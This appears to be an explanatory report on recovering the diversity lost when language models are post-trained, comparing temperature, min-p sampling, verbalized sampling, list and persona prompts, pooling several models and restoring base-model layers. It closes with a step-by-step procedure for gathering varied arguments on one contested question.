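Users of a finished model can't change its raters, training objective or example answers, but they can change the prompt and, in some tools, the settings for sampling each token. In theory, changing the temperature could completely undo the effect of typicality bias.

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If typicality bias has raised the base distribution to the power γ = 1 + α/β, drawing whole texts at a temperature of γ would give

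π(y | x)^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/(α + β)),

because βγ equals α + β. The exponent on the base probability is 1 again, so equally good answers return to their base proportions. In the earlier example with γ = 5, the three arguments would go from 91.9%, 7.1% and 0.9% back to 50%, 30% and 20%.

The temperature change also weakens the effect of quality. Suppose β is 0.1, α is 0.4, and one answer's true quality is 1 higher than another's. That difference multiplies the better answer's odds by about 22,000 after tuning, but by only 7.4 after the temperature change.

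Whole-text temperature would also help if the training objective had amplified a majority preference. Applying it to the standard solution gives exactly the distribution that Soft Preference Learning aims for, with η equal to βT. If 60% of raters prefer an argument and tuning at β = 0.1 has raised its share from 50% to 98.3%, a temperature of 10 would lower that share to 60%.

### Temperature applied token by token

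Chat software does not draw whole texts. It applies the temperature to each next token in turn, so the probability of a text becomes

π_T(y | x) = ∏ₜ [ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)^(1/T) / Zₜ ],

where Zₜ is the sum of all the next-token probabilities at that point, each raised to the power 1/T. The numerators multiply to π(y | x)^(1/T), just as they would for whole texts. But Zₜ depends on the words so far. At temperatures above 1, it is larger where the model has many plausible ways to continue, and dividing by it lowers the probability of texts that pass through those points.

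Suppose a base model makes two arguments equally often. The first has one possible wording, and the second has four, each with a probability of 12.5%. Tuning with γ = 2 squares the probability of each wording, which leaves the first argument with 80% and the second with 20%. Whole-text sampling at temperature 2 would restore the even split.

Suppose that the first word of an essay settles which of two arguments it makes, and that the arguments have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Token-by-token sampling at temperature 2 takes the square roots of these probabilities, which gives a ratio of 2 to 1. The second argument's share rises only to 33%, because the calculation for the first word does not depend on how many different essays could follow it.

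High temperatures also make unsuitable words more likely. If a model at temperature 1 gave 10,000 unsuitable tokens a combined probability of 0.01% at every step, divided equally, about 4% of 450-token essays would contain at least one. At temperature 1.5, the combined probability would rise to about 4.4% at each step, and an average essay would contain about 20. An essay may commit to its argument within a few words, but the higher temperature affects every word.

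Experiments also suggest that adjusting temperature is a poor substitute for changing training. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025) as finding that temperature cannot recover the variety lost in training.

### The dispute over min-p sampling

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. At each step, it discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction, often a tenth, of the most probable token's. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) to make output more creative while keeping it coherent.

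At a fixed temperature, min-p can only remove options, so any gain in variety has to come from the higher temperature that the filter makes usable. If the first word settled the argument in the γ = 5 example, min-p with a threshold of one tenth would discard both less common arguments at temperature 1, because 7.1% and 0.9% are less than a tenth of the most common argument's 91.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether min-p sampling increases diversity. Jiang and colleagues found that it slightly reduced extreme repetition but left most replies to the same request very similar, and they took this as a sign that developers would have to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was a bad test case because it had never been shown to increase diversity. They say that Nguyen and colleagues' first human evaluation of min-p omitted a third of the collected scores, relied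 on statistical tests that did not hold up, and misdescribed comments from annotators, who preferred a standard sampler more often than min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues then added a second human evaluation and concluded that it confirmed their claim. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, saying that min-p came out ahead in that study only at settings where its own quality and diversity were lower than at other settings. Schaeffer also led the reanalysis behind this criticism, so it is not an independent check. Even a clear win for min-p would be little evidence about the range of arguments, because the evaluations scored general quality and diversity.

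### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues recommend a version that instructs the model to write five possible responses to a request, each with a numerical probability. The prompt also instructs the model to sample at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10.

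The theory starts from a model so collapsed that it always gives its single most probable reply. Asked for a joke about coffee, it tells the same joke every time. If someone asks for five jokes, that single reply contains five jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most probable reply to a request for a list gives related items equal weight, while the most probable reply to a request for items with probabilities can approximate the distribution that the base model learned.

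One test of this used the names of US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' relative frequencies (KL divergence 0.12) in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. This is a favourable case because there are only 50 possible answers and any capable model can list them all.

In poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity, measured with embeddings, as a direct request. It also raised scores in a human evaluation by 25.7%. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than their smaller versions. After DPO, Tülu 3 kept about 24% of the base model's diversity when asked directly for a poem, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Asking for less probable responses raised diversity further, but asking for too many responses at once lowered their quality.

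None of the main experiments used argumentative essays. The closest was a simulated conversation in which one person tries to persuade another to donate money. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were much closer to those of real people, and the simulated donors resisted or changed their minds more realistically. This suggests that the method can recover different reactions to an argument, but it doesn't show whether the method recovers different arguments.

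### Lists with and without probabilities

A prompt for verbalized sampling makes two changes at once, asking for several answers and asking for their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested the changes separately in April 2026. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all the different answers in a set and divides by the highest possible total:

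coverage = (sum of quality scores of the different answers) / (highest possible sum for a set of that size).

An answer adds nothing if a classifier labels it equivalent to an earlier one, and adds little if a reward model scores its quality low on a scale from 1 to 10.

They first compared ways of collecting 50 answers to everyday requests, such as one for a simple way to remember the tangent formula. The table gives the average result for a model picked at random from 18 open models.

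| | One answer per reply | Two answers per reply | All possible answers in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers out of 50 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 27.8 |
| Average quality | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Diversity coverage | 9.9% | 13.2% | 18.1% |

Asking for a list of answers in one response doubled the number of different answers, probably because the earlier answers were in the model's context. On another set of questions, the answers in such lists were only about a third as long as single answers. Quality, as scored by a reward model, also fell towards the end of each list. The reward model may account for some of that fall, since reward models tend to score common arguments higher and the less common answers may come later.

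Liu and colleagues then added probabilities to the request for a full list. They tried each version in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The table shows coverage for 50 answers to open-ended questions. (The scores are low because full marks would take 200 different answers of the highest quality.)

| | List | List with probabilities |
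|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 10.00% | 9.24% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 8.91% | 9.05% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 11.01% | 8.65% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.30% | 7.30% |

They conclude that verbalized sampling performs about the same as a request for a full list, or worse. The scores in the table support this, but the lowest ones came from putting the request in the system prompt, whether or not it asked for probabilities. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities in the system prompt raised Llama's coverage from 72.0% to 79.2%, while asking for them in the user's message lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. Asking for probabilities had no consistent effect, and most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once.

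Zhang and colleagues did find that verbalized sampling beat plain lists in creative writing. Both results may be right. Liu and colleagues tested only two models, neither recent, and asked for every possible answer instead of five. They also gave credit for quality, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured diversity separately.

### Stated probabilities and human opinion

Even if asking models for probabilities does not produce more answers, the probabilities might show how common each answer is among people. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning to compare the spread of each model's answers with the spread of people's. Repeated samples from each model were too concentrated for a useful comparison, so the researchers asked the models to state a distribution over the possible responses instead.

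That choice is further evidence that repeated sampling misses alternatives a model can describe, but it does not show that the stated probabilities are accurate. On text experiments, the best model's average answers, which came from repeated sampling, explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The human data were consistent enough that about 93% could have been explained. So models were often wrong about the typical answer, apart from any errors in the spread around it.

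The experiments also supplied the possible responses, so they did not test whether a model can produce missing arguments itself. A model asked about cleanliness has to generate the argument about ritual purification before it can assign that argument a probability. A stated probability of 5% may indicate that an argument is unusual, but it is not a reliable estimate of the share of people who hold that view.

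### Asking for varied essays

Kim and colleagues tested whether a prompt brings back human arguments on contested questions. They asked each of their five models to write as many essays in one reply as the debate had human writers, and to vary the central claims, supporting arguments and structure as widely as possible.

The essays became much more varied. In the *New York Times* debates, the share of unique main arguments within each model's set was 45% for GPT, 53% for Minimax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, compared with 65.3% for people and 3.4% for the models' typical answers to the question alone. (The last figure compares different models with each other, so it is not strictly comparable.)

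Greater variety did not bring a matching increase in coverage of human arguments. Each model covered only about half of people's distinct main arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini, even though Gemini's arguments were more varied than people's. Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched no human argument in the same debate. In the cleanliness debate, for example, one model argued that Americans are dangerously inconsistent about hygiene when they move from private to public spaces. That point is reasonable, and nine writers cannot cover every argument on a subject, so an argument without a human match isn't necessarily a bad one.

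Recovering half of the human arguments may also be a better result than it sounds. The human unique rate was 65.3%, so about 35% of human arguments matched one from at least one of up to four other writers in the debate. A second panel of five similar writers would therefore probably have recovered well under half of the first panel's arguments. This rough estimate favours the models, because editors choose panel members who disagree with each other, while a separate panel might repeat the first one's range of specialities and match it more often. Kim and colleagues did not collect a second panel, so nobody knows how much of the missing half another group would have supplied.

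When Kim and colleagues pooled the arguments from all five models, coverage rose to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments made by several writers but only 67.8% of those made by only one. Broad, direct answers were the easiest to recover, and narrow proposals were the hardest. In the *Boston Review* forums, the pool covered 63.1% of human arguments, and only 27.6% of the pooled arguments matched something a person had written.

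The prompt also corrected the balance between sides. In two-sided debates, 49.6% of the essays supported the proposition, almost exactly the human share. The essays were still less emphatic than people's, with 66.4% taking a strong position. They also kept the models' usual structure, with direct argumentation in about 90% of paragraphs, compared with 71.5% in the human essays, which used more explanation and storytelling.

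### Supplying a position and a biography

Kim and colleagues gave the model more help in their other guided prompt. They included an anonymous description of one of the human writers, covering the writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that perspective. Because the prompt supplied the main argument, this tested whether the model would find varied supporting reasons.

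When models wrote essays from the question alone, 9.1% of their supporting reasons were unique. Asking for varied essays raised this to 22.9%. Asking a model to write as a series of different people who shared an argument raised it to an average of 18.4%, and the best model, Minimax, reached 22.2%. Both prompts left models below the 41.0% that people reached.

When all five models wrote as the same person, based on a short description, only 6.8% of their reasons were unique. The description kept the models to one perspective, and they developed it in nearly the same way. A real writer can draw on particular cases and experiences from their background, which the description cannot supply.

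Kim and colleagues did not test descriptions that leave out the main argument, though that test would be more useful to someone looking for new positions. For example, a model asked to write as a historian of advertising might bring up the nineteenth-century origins of the obsession with cleanliness without being told to.

### Rewording the request

A user could also still ask for a single answer but add a few words about originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such additions to requests for metaphors, using 12 topics, 15 models and 50 replies from each model. In the first they asked for a "creative" metaphor, and in the second for an original and memorable one without clichés. In the third they suggested taking inspiration from an unexpected field. In the fourth they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and in the fifth to think of what most language models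 would write and then do something else.

All five prompts raised the diversity of the embeddings. The poet prompt raised the effective rank of the pooled replies from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of embeddings spreads across. The prompt with the largest increase produced the shortest replies, so longer replies do not explain the gain.

A language model labelled each reply's core idea. The effective number of ideas per topic was 3.34 for the plain request, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the prompt to avoid what other models would write. Neither increase was statistically significant. Among replies that could be labelled, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of replies that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the count may have missed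 some new ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore claim only that prompts increase measured diversity and make the most common idea less dominant. Replies that look different may not contain different arguments. A reply can use a startling image and still compare time to a river, and a model told to be original might still defend moderation about cleanliness in a more surprising style.

### Combining several models

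Pooling raised recovery in the newspaper debates from about 52% to 73.9%, but it also multiplied the number of essays by five. Some of the rise may come from the extra essays, and Kim and colleagues do not report what one model would have recovered with five times as many.

The size of the rise shows that the models miss many of the same arguments. If each model had independently missed a random 48% of the human arguments, only about 3% would have been missing from the whole pool, but 26% were. Still, a few rare arguments depended on the choice of model. In the cleanliness debate, the essays on cultural differences, suburban control and ritual purification each had a match from only one of the five models, so a user with a single model would probably have missed all three.

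Liu and colleagues kept the total at 50 answers, which separates the benefit of using more models from that of having more answers. No model was best for every question. The best single model had an average coverage of 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each question would have given 33.0%. They trained a router, a small program that predicts which model will do best on a question, and coverage with it was 26.3%. When the router picked two models and each gave 25 answers, coverage was 26.7%.

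In a smaller test on ten questions, adding more models to the best ones did not help. But mixing models did help when the best ones weren't known in advance. Average coverage rose from 20.9% with one randomly chosen model to 22.9% with five and 24.3% with ten, and then levelled off.

Switching to a stronger model does not widen the range of answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had coverage of about 20% or 21% on the same questions, and they gave better answers than most of the open models but fewer different ones. The best single model by this measure was a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10. A user who wants well-developed arguments would probably not choose it, though it might be a cheap source of starting points.

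### Restoring layers from the base model

People who have a model's weights can change the model itself as well as the prompt. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and post-training changes the weights in them. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, copied one block of layers from the base model back into the tuned one. The combined model needs no further training and takes no more compute to run.

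To choose the block, they asked the model for random numbers and letters, such as a digit from 0 to 5, and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the valid answers. They picked the block that gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's probability on valid answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the block was six layers in the middle of the model.

Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring the block of layers raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes by an average of 42.5% and lowered quality scores from a judge model by 2.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park, the share of correct answers that appeared at least once rose by 169.5%, while precision fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack instead changed little, and restoring them at the end damaged quality in some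 models.

The hybrids also remained more diverse than the tuned models when both ran at a temperature of 1.5, and when both used verbalized sampling on the questions with many answers. So neither the sampling setting nor the prompt had brought out all the available variety. This is promising but indirect evidence about arguments, because Zhang, Wang and Soh did not test essays on contested questions. Users of closed models also can't use the method, because the companies keep the weights private.

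### Whether changes at the time of use can be enough

These results seem to conflict with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing only how the model is used. But they tested only one such change, removing the written reasoning, and didn't ask any model for a list, a distribution or a set of different essays.

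Their results are good evidence that the range of replies to ordinary prompts had narrowed. But a request for several answers is a different prompt, with its own distribution of replies. The same Tülu 3 weights kept 24% of the base model's diversity under one prompt and 66.8% under another, so a loss that training built into the weights can shrink when the prompt changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about min-p: the failure of one method says nothing about the others.

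No prompt in these studies recovered all the missing variety. Verbalized sampling did not recover a third of the base model's diversity in the Tülu 3 poems, and five models asked for varied essays still missed about a third of the arguments that only one person had made. Prompts also help only the people who use them, so someone who asks a plain question and reads one reply will still get the typical argument, unless the company running the model rewrites the request before the model receives it.

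### A procedure for one question

The evidence suggests a procedure for gathering arguments on a single question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for some steps comes from tasks other than generating arguments.

1. Ask for claims before essays. A suitable request is: "List as many different main arguments as you can that a thoughtful writer might defend on this question, in one sentence each, including ones that few people would make." Put it in the message itself. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, lists gave twice as many different answers as separate requests. Adding probabilities is optional, since they made no consistent difference, but a request for improbable answers did increase diversity in creative writing.

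2. Send the same request to models from two or more other companies. Pooling five models raised coverage of human arguments from about half to 73.9% in the newspaper debates, and the match for the essay on ritual purification came from only one of them.

3. Ask who else might write about the subject, and request claims from each of those people separately. For cleanliness, they might include a historian of advertising, a nurse, an anthropologist and a priest. This step has the weakest support. Kim and colleagues found that descriptions of writers made supporting reasons somewhat more varied, but they supplied the main arguments themselves.

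4. Merge the duplicates by hand. Two claims belong together if they make the same core proposal, whatever their wording. Schaeffer and colleagues' results show how easily new wording can pass for a new idea, and language models tend to count rephrased opinions as separate ones. If 60 claims reduce to 18 arguments, and nine of those appeared only once, then roughly 9/60, or 15%, of further claims from the same sources would be new. (This is the Good-Turing estimate from statistics. It is only approximate here, because the items in a list are not independent.) When the figure is low, more requests of the same kind are a waste of time.

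5. Develop each promising argument in its own request, and ask for particular cases, dates and sources that a reader can check. Answers in long lists were short and became worse towards the end, and the models' supporting reasons were often general. One capable model is usually enough for this step, because five models writing from the same position gave almost the same reasons.

6. Search for what people have written. Even the pool of five models missed about a third of the arguments made by a single writer, and ordinary web search returned more varied claims than any model that Wright and colleagues tested. The search should start with the kinds of writer whose arguments seem thinnest on the list. For cleanliness, that could mean looking for essays by scholars of religion, or by people who grew up with different standards of hygiene.
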